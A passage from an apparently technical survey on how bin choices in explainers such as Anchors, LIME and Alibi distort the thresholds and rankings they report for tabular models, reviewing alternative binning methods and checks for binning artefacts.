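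How far a feature moves in the ranking also depends on the gaps between attributions. If two features have attributions of 0.050 and 0.049, a change of 0.002 can swap them, but if they have 0.20 and 0.05, even Patel's largest median change of 0.0215 can't. The 2026 study found the reverse of Patel's pattern. Attributions hardly changed in size between runs, but the features often changed rank. For a neural network on ACS Income, the top three features differed in 24% of comparisons. Binning could therefore reorder the features on one dataset but not on another, even if it changed the attributions by the same amount.

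Neither study tells us much about what would happen with other data or models. Both use US census data and bin only one numeric feature, age. The only other feature either study regroups is race. Both also use tree-based models, whose output jumps at thresholds, so changing someone's age by a few years can have no effect or a sudden one. A model with smoother output might respond differently. Hwang and colleagues changed age and race separately, and neither study binned several numeric features at once, although LIME and Alibi bin every numeric feature by default.

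## Does a threshold in a rule show what the model learned?

When only the explainer uses bins, changing them leaves the model's predictions the same but can change the threshold in a rule. Suppose a model uses only income and approves every applicant who earns more than 62. The decision to be explained is for an applicant who earns 80, and the rule needs a precision of 0.95.

If the reference incomes are uniform from 0 to 100, quartile bins have edges at 25, 50 and 75. If they are uniform from 0 to 120, the edges are 30, 60 and 90.

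| Reference incomes | Conditions available | Precision | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | above 25, above 50, above 75 | 0.51, 0.76, 1 | above 75 |
| 0 to 120 | above 30, above 60, at most 90 | 0.64, 0.967, 0.31 | above 60 |

Both rows describe the same model, and neither rule contains its threshold of 62. The model approves someone who earns 70, but "above 75" doesn't cover them. It rejects someone who earns 61, even though they satisfy "above 60".

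A single rule locates the model's threshold only roughly. With reference incomes from 0 to 100, the search returns "above 75" for any income cutoff between 52.5 and about 76, assuming exact precisions and a beam wide enough to compare coverage. With incomes from 0 to 120, it returns "above 60" for any cutoff between 34.5 and 63. Someone with both rules can conclude the cutoff lies between 52.5 and 63, but only if they already know the model has a single income cutoff.

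### Four claims a reader might draw

A reader could take the rule "if income is above 75, approve" to mean any of the following:

- An income above 75 is enough for approval here.
- The model uses income.
- The model doesn't use the features that the rule leaves out.
- The model's decision changes at 75.

A valid anchor directly supports only the claim that its condition is enough for the prediction, and only for inputs like those the explainer tested. There is some evidence that this claim holds on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied rules made for one set of inputs to a separate test set, using three datasets and three types of model. The average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and fell below the 95% target in only two of the nine combinations. However, the test rows came from the same datasets. If a bank applied the rule "above 60" to applicants whose incomes were uniform between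 50 and 70, the rule's precision would be 0.8 instead of 0.967.

A model usually uses the features named in a rule, but the rule doesn't prove that it does. A feature the model ignores can enter a rule through sampling luck or correlation. Suppose the applicant earns 70, the reference incomes run from 0 to 100, and the table also records who owns a second car. Everyone who earns more than 65 owns one, and no one else does. With quartile bins, the best condition on income is "above 50", with a precision of 0.76. Seldon's code then tests "income above 50 and owns a second car" on pairs of values copied from real rows. All the copied incomes are above 65, so the precision is 1 and the search returns this rule. The model has never used the car column, which appears in the rule only because the bins have no edge near the model's cutoff of 62.

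A rule is no evidence that the model ignores the features it leaves out, as the A-or-B example showed. This is true even of an empty rule, which has no conditions. A rule is empty when at least 95% of all test inputs get the same prediction as the explained one. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns more than 3 and no one else. It approves 97% of the applicants in the 0-to-100 sample, so any approved applicant would get an empty rule, even though an income above 3 is necessary for approval. This contradicts Seldon's Alibi guide, which says an empty rule indicates that no salient subset of features is necessary for the prediction.

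A valid anchor also does not show that the decision changes at the stated value, though the usual wording suggests that it does. For example, the same guide attributes one man's high predicted income to the fact that he is married and aged between 35 and 45. If 35 and 45 are bin edges, the model might give the same prediction for a married man of 34 or 60.

### When a rule narrows down the model

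Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what a person can learn about a model from an anchor. They start with all the models the person considers possible, such as all decision trees. Knowing the prediction rules out every tree that gives a different output for the explained input. The anchor, which they define as a rule with its exact precision, also rules out every tree for which the rule has a different precision.

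They call an anchor informative if this second step limits what the model could predict on other inputs. Formally, on a large enough random sample of inputs, there must be some chance that the remaining trees can produce fewer patterns of outputs than they could before the anchor was known. Their theorem has three parts:

- If the trees can have any depth, an anchor with a precision below 1 is never informative.
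- If the trees have a known maximum depth, anchors are informative.
- If the precision is exactly 1, anchors are informative even for trees of any depth.

The theorem assumes numeric features whose joint distribution has a positive density, so every region of the input space has some chance of occurring. Each split in a tree uses one feature. The tree outputs a score between −1 and 1, whose sign gives the predicted class.

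The proof of the first part constructs a tree that fits the anchor but gives any chosen predictions on a finite list of inputs. With enough splits, the tree can have a tiny box around each input whose chosen prediction is the opposite of the explained one. The boxes can be small enough to fit within the share of the rule's region that its precision allows to have the opposite prediction. Giving the opposite prediction to a little more of the region then brings the precision to exactly the stated value.

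The rule "income above 60" has a precision of 0.967, so 3.3% of the cases it covers are rejected. In the example model, these are the incomes from 60 to 62. Another model could approve those incomes and reject a narrow band around 85, and the rule and its precision would be the same. The rule alone therefore doesn't guarantee approval for someone who earns 85.

The precision is still meaningful for a bank, which has a fixed model and receives new applicants, whereas the proof chooses the tree after seeing the sample. If those applicants resemble the reference data, the model will approve about 97% of those who earn more than 60. The theorem concerns which models a person can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work.

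The conditions that make anchors informative are also hard to meet in practice. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* leaves, and the proof for limited depth uses samples that need all of them. This takes about a thousand points for a depth of 10, but about 10¹⁵ for a depth of 50. A forest of 200 trees can be rewritten as one tree, but that tree may be extremely deep. Sampling also cannot confirm perfect precision. Even if 1,000 test inputs all get the same prediction, the 95% lower confidence limit for the precision is about 0.997.

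Binning can make a model simple enough for its anchors to be informative, but only if the model itself receives the binned values. Its output is then constant within each cell, so its outputs for one input from every cell determine the whole model. A rule that covers several cells also narrows down the possible models, because only some of them would give it the stated precision. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP and models that are constant within each cell of an equal-width grid. Bins used only in the explainer don't restrict the model in this way.

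Collecting more rules doesn't necessarily help, because the negative result also holds for any finite number of anchors whose regions don't overlap. Knowing more about the model does help, and Günther and colleagues recommend that explanations come with information about its complexity. In the income example, knowing that the model had a single cutoff narrowed the range to between 52.5 and 63.

### Sufficiency and consistency scores

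*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two scores for how well explanations match a model's predictions. Sufficiency is the share of inputs that get the same prediction as the explained input, among all inputs that satisfy the explanation. For an anchor, this is its precision. Consistency is the same share among only the inputs that received the same explanation. Averaging either score over all inputs gives a score for the explainer.

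The income model is an example of how the scores differ. The table uses reference incomes from 0 to 100, quartile bins and a search that compares the coverage of rules. If no rule reaches a precision of 0.95, the search returns the most precise one it found.

| Applicant's income | Prediction | Rule | Sufficiency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | reject | at most 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 to 62 | reject | at most 75 | 0.83 | 1 |
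| 62 to 75 | approve | above 50 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Above 75 | approve | above 75 | 1 | 1 |

The average sufficiency is 0.948 and the average consistency is 1, although none of the rules contains the model's threshold. Consistency doesn't detect even the two rules that fall short of the precision target. An applicant who earns 55 satisfies both the rule "at most 75", which predicts rejection, and the rule "above 50", which predicts approval. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely because anchors have high precision, but that argument doesn't apply to these fallback rules.

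The precision threshold affects sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues explained the same Adult record with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95. The 0.5 rule applied to 7,438 test records, and 94.8% of them had the same prediction as the explained record. The 0.95 rule applied to only 1,690, and 97.9% of them had the same prediction. Both rules had a consistency of 1. The 0.95 rule included the condition that `fnlwgt` was at most 116,736. This column is a census weight that estimates how many people a record represents, so it is an odd reason to predict a low income.

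Consistency depends on which explanations count as the same. If all the rules in the income table count as one explanation because they all name income, consistency falls from 1 to 0.53. Dasgupta and colleagues found larger changes with SHAP on the Adult data. The estimated consistency was 0.02 with unrounded attributions, 0.11 with two decimals and 0.95 with one. They also proved that SHAP's true consistency is perfect. The low estimates occur because their estimator scores any explanation that appears only once in the sample as zero.

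Finer bins can lower estimated consistency because they allow more distinct rules, and each rule then occurs less often. To see how much data the estimator needs, Dasgupta and colleagues tested it on decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true scores were 1. With 2,048 leaves, and therefore 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate needed 4,300 records to reach 0.9. A drop in estimated consistency after adding bins may therefore mean only that the sample is too small.

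Both scores also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the Adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency of four explainers in one group and SHAP in the other. In the income example, "above 60" has a precision of 0.95 on the 0-to-100 sample and 0.967 on the 0-to-120 sample.

### What people do with rules

In the 2018 user study, Ribeiro and colleagues first showed students ten predictions without explanations, then added one explanation, then a second. Before and after each round, the students predicted the model's output for ten random cases and could answer "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. On the Adult data, they answered 43.1% of the cases after seeing one anchor and 89.2% after seeing one LIME explanation. Given their accuracy on those cases, they got roughly four out of ten right and none wrong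 with an anchor, compared with six right and three wrong with LIME.

On data about whether released prisoners were arrested again, the students' accuracy after one explanation was 97.8% with anchors and 98.1% with LIME. After a second explanation, it was 95.8% with anchors and 72.9% with LIME. This suggests that rules help people recognise when they don't know the answer, but the students didn't have to say where the model's decision changes.

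Later work found a smaller benefit. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases, which included LIME on tabular data but not Anchors. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports human accuracies in one of their tests of 70.7% without explanations, 75.8% with Anchors and 81.9% with LIME, with margins of 7 to 9 points. Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped. This makes another result from the 2018 study, that 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, weaker evidence that anchors help.

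Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied comprehension and trust among 818 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Of these, 438 each saw one of six types of explanation display for seven loan decisions by a model that favoured men. Anchors had the lowest average comprehension score (23.0, compared with 41.2 for LIME) but the second-highest trust score (53.9, compared with 50.2 for LIME). Across all six displays, people who understood the model better tended to trust it slightly less, mainly because they noticed its bias.

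The comprehension questions put Anchors at a disadvantage because they were about which feature had the most predictive power and which factors pushed the model towards its decision, and an anchor doesn't rank or weight features. The low score is still a warning for anyone who uses anchors to find out which features matter most. Kaufman and colleagues also gave every display the same feature order and contribution values, so their results may not apply to the tools' normal output.

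Neither the 2018 study nor the 2025 study varied the bins, so we can't use them to estimate how often people mistake a bin edge for the model's threshold. Researchers could test this by showing two groups rules from the same model, with different bins for each group, and asking where the model's decision changes.

### Checks for binning artefacts

The easiest check is to change the number of bins. In the income example with reference incomes from 0 to 100, three bins give "above 66.7", four give "above 75", seven give "above 71.4" and eight give "above 62.5". A threshold that moves like this comes from the bins. If it doesn't move, the two sets of bins may share an edge. Six bins also give "above 66.7", for example, because they include both edges of the three-bin version. Bin counts with no common factor, such as four, five and seven, never put an edge at the same percentile. This check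 can show that a threshold is unreliable, but it doesn't directly reveal the correct one.

Shifting the edges while keeping the number of bins gives more information. Moving the percentiles from 25, 50 and 75 to 20, 45 and 70 changes the rule to "above 70", and moving them to 15, 40 and 65 changes it to "above 65". At 5, 30 and 55, no rule reaches a precision of 0.95, because "above 55" has a precision of 0.84. Precision starts to fall once the edge drops below 62, which shows where the model's threshold is. The result is harder to interpret in a table with several numeric features, because Alibi applies one list of percentiles to all of them, so a new rule may be due to a shifted edge on a different feature.

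Resampling the reference data shows how much the bin edges depend on which rows are in the sample. With 1,000 incomes between 0 and 100, redrawing the rows with replacement would usually put the top quartile edge between about 72 and 78. "Above 75" would look stable because every resample comes from the same population. Only data from a different source, such as another year or another branch of the bank, could reveal the change to "above 60".

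New reference data change both the bin edges and the test inputs, because Alibi takes both from the same sample. To separate the two effects, a user can choose percentiles that keep the edges at their old values. In the 0-to-120 sample, the old edges of 25, 50 and 75 are at the 20.8th, 41.7th and 62.5th percentiles. With these percentiles, the search returns "above 75" again, so the edges caused the original change, not the test inputs.

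A feature sweep avoids the bins by changing income in small steps, keeping the applicant's other features fixed, and recording the model's prediction at each step. Kaufman and colleagues included a graph of this kind, called a ceteris-paribus profile, among their six displays. For the income model, a sweep from 0 to 100 in steps of 1 takes 101 model runs and shows that the decision changes between 62 and 63.

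However, a sweep describes the model only for one set of values of the other features. For the original input in the A-or-B example, sweeping either feature alone would show no change, because the other is enough for a "yes". Repeating the sweep for several applicants helps, but it may still miss interactions and can create unrealistic combinations of values.

Alibi also offers a clue that takes less work to get. By default, it stores up to ten test inputs that satisfy the rule but get a different prediction. For "above 60", these would all have incomes between 60 and 62, which points to the true threshold. For "above 75", there would be no such inputs.

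Before attributing a changed rule to the bins, users should re-run the explainer several times with the same bins and different random seeds. In Patel's experiment, most of the changes that binning caused in LIME's coefficients were no larger than the variation between re-runs. If a rule appears in all of 20 runs, we can be 95% confident that it would appear in at least 86% of further runs. But a repeatable rule can still have a different threshold from the model's. With the same quartile bins, "income above 75" would appear in every run, even though the model's threshold is 62.

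Finally, users can test the whole procedure on a model whose thresholds they know. *A Sea of Words* did this with text models whose important words were known in advance. For the loan example, a user could write three simple models that approve incomes above 55, 62 and 70 respectively, then explain each one with the bank's reference data and settings. With quartile bins on incomes from 0 to 100, all three explanations would give "above 75" for an applicant who earns 80, so this setup can't tell the models apart. The test measures how precisely the explainer can locate a threshold, but it can't show where the bank's real model has one. A real model with many interacting features may also be harder to explain than the test models.

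## Do other ways of placing thresholds work better?

With quartile bins, the three loan models with cutoffs of 55, 62 and 70 all get the same rule for an applicant who earns 80. An explainer could give each model a different rule if it had a bin edge where that model's prediction changes. Researchers have proposed several ways to find such edges, and some methods don't use bins until the rule is complete. Most of the experiments don't test explanations directly but measure something related, such as how well a set of bins separates the labels in a dataset.

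### Cutting where the predictions change

Percentile edges depend only on the data. Sokol and Flach argue that an explainer should use the model's predictions as well, so that inputs in the same cell get the same prediction as far as possible. This is prediction-aware binning. To compare sets of bins, they calculate the impurity of each cell. For a classifier, it is

G = Σ_c p_c (1 − p_c)

where p_c is the share of the cell's rows that belong to class *c*. Impurity is 0 if all the rows are in one class and, with two classes, 0.5 if they are evenly split. For numeric outputs, the variance within the cell takes the place of G. The overall score is the average over all cells, weighted by the number of rows in each.

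For the model that approves incomes above 62, the quartile bin from 50 to 75 contains 48% rejections and 52% approvals, so its impurity is 0.499. The other three bins are pure, so the weighted average impurity is 0.125. A single edge at 62 reduces that average to 0 with two bins instead of four.

A decision tree searches for edges like this one. At each step it makes the cut that lowers impurity most, then does the same on both sides. Fitting a tree to the model's predictions doesn't require knowing how the model works inside. However, gaps in the sample limit how precisely the tree can place an edge. None of the ten loan applicants in the earlier example has an income between 60 and 80, so a tree that cuts halfway between neighbouring values would put its edge at 70 wherever the model's cutoff lies in that gap. Running the model on a few made-up incomes between 60 and 80 would locate the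 cutoff more precisely.

Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartile bins on four datasets: wine types, breast cancer diagnoses, Boston house prices and the progression of diabetes. Trees generally reached similar purity with far fewer cells. On the housing data, a tree needed 80 cells to beat the quartile bins, which had 441 cells containing data. On the diabetes data, a tree needed 224 cells, compared with 428 for the quartile bins.

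The quartile bins had an advantage on the housing data because a cell with one row is always pure. The data has 506 rows, so their 441 occupied cells hold little more than one row each. The tree's 80 cells hold about six rows each, so its result is more impressive than it looks from the scores alone. On the diabetes data, which has 442 rows, the winning tree had about two rows per cell. Neither set of cells would be much use for explanation.

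Two choices in the experiment limit what it can show about explanations. There was no model to explain, so the score used the true labels in place of predictions and measures how well the bins separate outcomes in the data, which a model may not follow closely. The experiment also scored the trees on the same rows used to fit them. A tree with enough cells always gets a perfect score on those rows, even if it has only fitted noise, whereas quartile bins never use the labels. A fairer test would fit the tree to one sample of a model's predictions and measure purity on another.

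Trees can also miss thresholds that quartile bins include. Suppose features A and B are uniform between 0 and 100, and a model outputs "yes" when exactly one of them is above 50. Wherever the tree makes its first cut, half the inputs on each side get a "yes", so no cut lowers the impurity and the cut's position depends on chance. Quartile bins have an edge at 50 on both features, so all inputs in a cell get the same output. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that trees usually choose cuts greedily, one at a time, and suggest that methods that consider several features at once could do better.

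Even with better edges, a rule can leave out a feature that the model uses. For the earlier model that outputs "yes" if A is above 50 or B is above 60, a tree with three cells finds both thresholds. But if an Anchors search with a wide beam uses these edges to explain A = 55 and B = 65, it still returns only "A above 50".

An explainer can fit one tree to the whole dataset or a new tree around each input it explains. Sokol and Flach prefer local trees because edges that suit the whole dataset may not suit a particular neighbourhood. However, two similar applicants may then get explanations with different edges, so local trees lose the guarantee of identical explanations within a fixed cell. A local tree can also replace the linear surrogate that Sokol and Flach criticise.

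### Turning counterfactuals into bin edges

A counterfactual is a small change to an input that alters the model's prediction, such as raising an applicant's income from 55 to 63 to turn a rejection into an approval. *Supervised Feature Compression based on Counterfactual Analysis* (Piccialli, Romero Morales and Salvatore, 2022) uses many counterfactuals to find where a model's predictions change.

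For each row that the model classifies correctly, the method looks for the smallest change that gives the opposite prediction. By default, it measures a change by scaling all features from 0 to 1, adding up how much each one changes, and then adding 0.1 for every feature changed. The changed row, called a counterfactual, has to pass the model's threshold by a small step. For each feature, this step is the smallest gap between neighbouring values in the training data. The method then moves back by that step to set the bin edge.

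Suppose incomes are in whole thousands, so the step is 1, and the model's cutoff is 62. The counterfactual for a rejected applicant who earns 55 is 63, and subtracting the step gives an edge at 62. For an approved applicant who earns 80, the counterfactual is 61, and adding the step gives 62 again.

This method can find thresholds that a feature sweep misses. For A = 55 and B = 65 in the A-or-B model, the closest counterfactual lowers A to just under 50 and B to just under 60, which gives a bin edge for each feature.

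Different rows often produce the same edge. A setting called *Q* controls how many edges to keep, from all of them at *Q* = 0 to only the most frequent ones as *Q* approaches 1. Features without any edges drop out of the binned data.

Piccialli and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with 10 to 191 features. The model was a gradient-boosted ensemble of 100 trees, each with a single split. They binned the data at the edges the method found, then trained decision trees at most three levels deep on the binned data. With *Q* at 0.7, these small trees were about as accurate as small trees trained with all the edges on every dataset except `magic`. In `magic`, almost 20% of the training rows were in cells where most rows belonged to the opposite class, so even the best possible classifier on the binned data would have misclassified them. Finding the edges took 8 to 25 seconds per training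 set.

These results show that a few dozen well-chosen edges can preserve the information needed to predict the labels. They don't show that the edges beat percentile bins, because the edges were compared only with exact values and with another method that takes thresholds from tree ensembles. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the true labels, not with the model. An ensemble of single-split trees is also an easy case, since every split is already a threshold on one feature.

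All prediction-aware binning is limited when a feature has no single value at which the model's decision changes. When Piccialli and colleagues used a different model, a linear support vector machine, on the Boston data, the edges spread over almost the whole range of values. Such a model bases its decision on a weighted sum of the features, so the value at which one feature changes the decision depends on the others. For example, if a bank approves everyone whose income and savings add up to more than 100, there is no single income threshold, because an applicant with savings of 40 needs an income above 60 and one with savings of 10 needs an income above 90.

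A model whose output rises steadily with income has no threshold either. If incomes are uniformly distributed, a regression tree with two levels of cuts, fitted to the model's predictions, still splits incomes at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, exactly where quartile bins would. So edges taken from predictions are not always thresholds the model uses. When counterfactuals give many different edges for one feature, that spread is a reason not to explain the feature with a single number.

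### Rules without prior binning

Amoukou and Brunel propose "sufficient rules", which need no bins beforehand. Their method starts by finding the smallest set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same. For a set *S*, it estimates

P(prediction = *y* | the features in *S* have the values *x_S*)

where *y* is the prediction for the explained input and *x_S* are that input's values. The set is large enough once this probability reaches a chosen level, such as 0.9. The method then looks for the largest box around *x_S* in which every point meets the same requirement.

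An anchor has to meet its precision requirement only on average over its box. In the A-or-B model, "A above 46" meets a requirement of 0.95 because most of the inputs it covers have A above 50. But among inputs with A = 48, only 40% get a "yes". A sufficient rule can't include that value, so its box has to start at 50. Sufficient rules therefore avoid the error that remains in an anchor even when the bins are very fine.

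The probabilities come from a random forest. The program ignores the features outside *S* by sending an input down both branches whenever a tree splits on one of them. It then estimates the probabilities from the training rows that share all the leaves the input reaches. The estimate is constant between the forest's split points, so the edges of the box are always split points. The program starts with the small region around the explained input and merges it with neighbouring regions that also meet the requirement.

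The method still takes its thresholds from a list, but the list comes from a trained forest. If that forest is the model being explained, the thresholds are the model's own. For another kind of model, the user has to fit a forest to its predictions, and the rule may then contain a threshold that the forest uses but the model doesn't. Amoukou and Brunel proved that, under certain conditions on the forest and the data, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. This doesn't guarantee that any particular threshold is accurate in a finite sample.

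One test used synthetic data with 100 features, in which the output was X₁ + X₂ if X₅ was at most 0 and X₃ + X₄ otherwise. For an input with X₅ = 0.68, the rule contained the condition "X₅ > 0", which is the true threshold. However, X₅ was normally distributed around 0, so its median was also 0, and quartile bins would have had an edge there too.

Amoukou and Brunel also compared their sufficient rules with anchors for random forests trained on three real datasets. The sufficient rules covered more unseen cases on all three (30% against 23% on the Compas criminal justice data, for example) and were at least as accurate. The longest sufficient rules had 7 to 9 conditions, compared with 11 to 21 for the longest anchors.

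To test stability, they took 100 inputs from each dataset and made 50 copies of each, adding random noise too small to change the prediction. They then counted how many different rules each method gave for the copies.

| Dataset | Different rules from Anchors | Different sufficient rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 10 | 1.5 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 6.83 | 1.1 |
| Employee attrition | 14 | 1.13 |

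Bins explain at most part of this gap. On Compas, Anchors gave an average of 7 different rules even when the copies were identical to the original input, so much of the variation came from its random sampling. The rest came from the noise, and bins may have contributed to its effect. Percentile edges in a column of whole numbers often fall on common values, such as 40 hours a week. When 40 is an edge, adding noise to a value of exactly 40 moves it into the next bin about half the time.

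The comparison also favours sufficient rules because they all came from one fixed forest, whereas Anchors drew new samples for every rule. Training a new forest each time would show how much randomness changes sufficient rules too. Isolating the effect of bins would require running the Anchors search with the forest's split points as bin edges and everything else unchanged.

Sufficient rules follow the real relationships between features, so a feature that the model ignores can look sufficient if it closely tracks one that the model uses. Anchors partly avoids this problem.

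### Binning after the rules are found

Another option is to find rules with exact thresholds and bin those thresholds afterwards. Stańczyk, Zielosko and Baron (2020), in *Discretisation of conditions in decision rules induced for continuous data*, tried this with rules for identifying the author of a text. One dataset had texts by Edith Wharton and Mary Johnston, and the other had texts by Jack London and James Curwood. The 24 features were the frequencies of common words and punctuation marks.

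They derived rules from the exact frequencies, binned the data, and replaced the threshold in each condition with the number of the bin that contained it. For comparison, they derived rules from data they had already binned. The table gives the accuracy of small sets of rules on new texts with equal-frequency (percentile) bins, averaged over the numbers of bins they tried.

| Authors | Exact thresholds | Binned afterwards | Binned first |
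|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton or Johnston | 59.7% | 71.4% | 67.0% |
| London or Curwood | 53.5% | 62.1% | 58.8% |

Binning afterwards worked better than binning first with every type of bin in the study. It also worked better than exact thresholds, largely because the exact rules were so specific that about 14% to 21% of the new texts satisfied none of them. When Stańczyk and colleagues instead used every rule that the data supported, every text satisfied at least one, and percentile bins lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 91.2% for one pair of authors and from 93.3% to 89.7% for the other. Deriving so many rules took several days per dataset, but they could then test hundreds of different bins without deriving the rules again.

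Bins that took the author labels into account did surprisingly badly at first, with an accuracy of only 50% in some cases. This was mainly because the training and test texts had been binned separately, so "bin 2" could mean different ranges in each. A binned rule carries over to new data only if the new data is binned with the same edges. Applying the training edges to both sets of texts raised one of these results from 50% to 91.1%.

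Label-aware bins also did worse than percentile bins in a later experiment without this problem. In *On Effectiveness of Rule Classifiers under Transformations of Input Domain*, a 2026 conference paper, Stańczyk and Baron used a rule-learning program called MODLEM, which sets its own thresholds midway between neighbouring values from different classes. They binned the 12 input features one at a time before running MODLEM, and tested 681 versions of each dataset.

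With quartile bins on every feature, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.6% for one pair of authors and from 79.3% to 79.7% for the other. Two label-aware methods lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points, and using only two percentile bins per feature lowered it by 5.7 and 11.1 points. Binning only some features sometimes worked better than binning all of them, but with 681 versions to choose from, the best one will look good partly by luck.

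These results are weak evidence about explanations of a fixed model, because the rules in both studies were themselves the classifier and didn't explain a separate model. Real labels are noisy, and coarse bins can stop a program from learning the noise. A model normally gives the same output for the same input, so an explainer has no such noise to remove and loses detail with coarse bins.

If an explainer binned thresholds only after its search, the bins would not affect which feature enters a rule. In the A-or-B model, a search with exact thresholds could use either A or B, whatever the number of bins. But the final wording could still be wrong. If the search finds "income above 62" and the program replaces 62 with its quartile bin, the rule becomes "income in the third bin or higher", which means above 50, and its precision drops from 1 to 0.76. An explainer that works this way should recalculate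 precision after binning or print the exact threshold next to the bin.

### Cutting where other features change

*PARs* (Feng, 2023) chooses bin edges based on how features depend on one another. It explains why a row of data is abnormal by finding a rule that normal rows follow and the abnormal row breaks. For a water tank, the rule might be "if the level is above 10 and the pump is on, the valve should be open".

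The method chooses bin edges by training a separate decision tree to predict each feature from the numeric features other than itself. It collects the thresholds from all the trees and prioritizes those that reduce uncertainty most. It drops an edge if the resulting bin would hold too few rows, normally less than 1% of the data.

Feng compared these edges with ten equal-width bins and ten bins from k-means, which groups nearby values, on 17 datasets.

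| Edges | True anomalies with at least one rule | Average score of the best rule (maximum 6) |
|---|---|---|
| From dependencies between features | 91% | 5.37 |
| K-means | 84% | 5.12 |
| Equal-width | 83% | 4.99 |

The score combines how many rows a rule applies to with how reliably it holds, and reliability counts five times as much. Most of the difference in the middle column comes from a few datasets. On a set of 340 stamps, the share was 86% with dependency-based edges but only 27% and 29% with the other two methods. On eleven datasets, all three methods found rules for at least 98% of the anomalies.

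The comparison didn't include percentile bins. They might have done better than equal-width bins, which can hold too few rows to appear in any rule.

Dependency-based edges also serve a different purpose from edges placed by the other methods. Feng aims to explain why the data are abnormal, not why a particular detector flagged them. The edges would be the same for every detector, so they can't show where one detector's decision changes.

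### What percentile bins keep in their favour

Percentile bins are the cheapest option. The software only has to sort each column once, and it can do so before a model exists.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bins | nothing | none |
| Tree fitted to predictions | predictions | one tree per dataset, or one per explained input |
| Counterfactual edges | predictions and, in the tested version, the model's internal splits or weights | one optimisation problem per row |
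| Sufficient rules | predictions | a forest, then up to 1,024 sets of features per input |
| Binning afterwards | predictions | a search over exact thresholds |
| Dependency-based edges | nothing | one tree per feature |

The extra computing time isn't always large. Fitting a single tree is quick compared with the thousands of model runs that an explainer may need anyway. Access to the model can be a bigger obstacle. The counterfactual method, as tested, works for tree ensembles and linear models, but it uses their splits or weights, which an outside auditor who can only send inputs to a model doesn't have.

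Percentile binning also uses the same bins for every model. This matters most with LIME, whose coefficients for two linear models are comparable only if both models get the same bins. In the earlier example, with values from −10 to 10 and an explained value of 1, LIME gives a coefficient of 6.67 for a model with a slope of 2 and four bins, but 10 for a model with a slope of 1 and two bins, so the model that depends less on the feature appears to depend on it more.

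Bins fixed in advance are also harder to manipulate. In the attack by Hwang and colleagues, a vendor tuned the bin edges to make age look unimportant. Requiring quartile bins on an agreed sample would prevent this. Edges fitted to a model are harder to check, because an auditor would have to repeat the fit to tell whether the vendor had tuned them.

Using the same bins for every model can hide differences, however. Under quartile bins, the models with cutoffs of 55 and 70 both get "above 75", so an analyst comparing their explanations would see no difference. One compromise is to find each model's thresholds separately, add them all to the quartile edges, and use the combined list for every model. With edges at 25, 50, 55, 70 and 75, an Anchors search that compares coverage would return "above 55" for one model and "above 70" for the other.

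In Alibi, a user could do this by adding the 55th and 70th percentiles to the list of cuts. All numeric columns share that list, so each percentile added for income would also add a cut to age, hours worked and every other numeric column.
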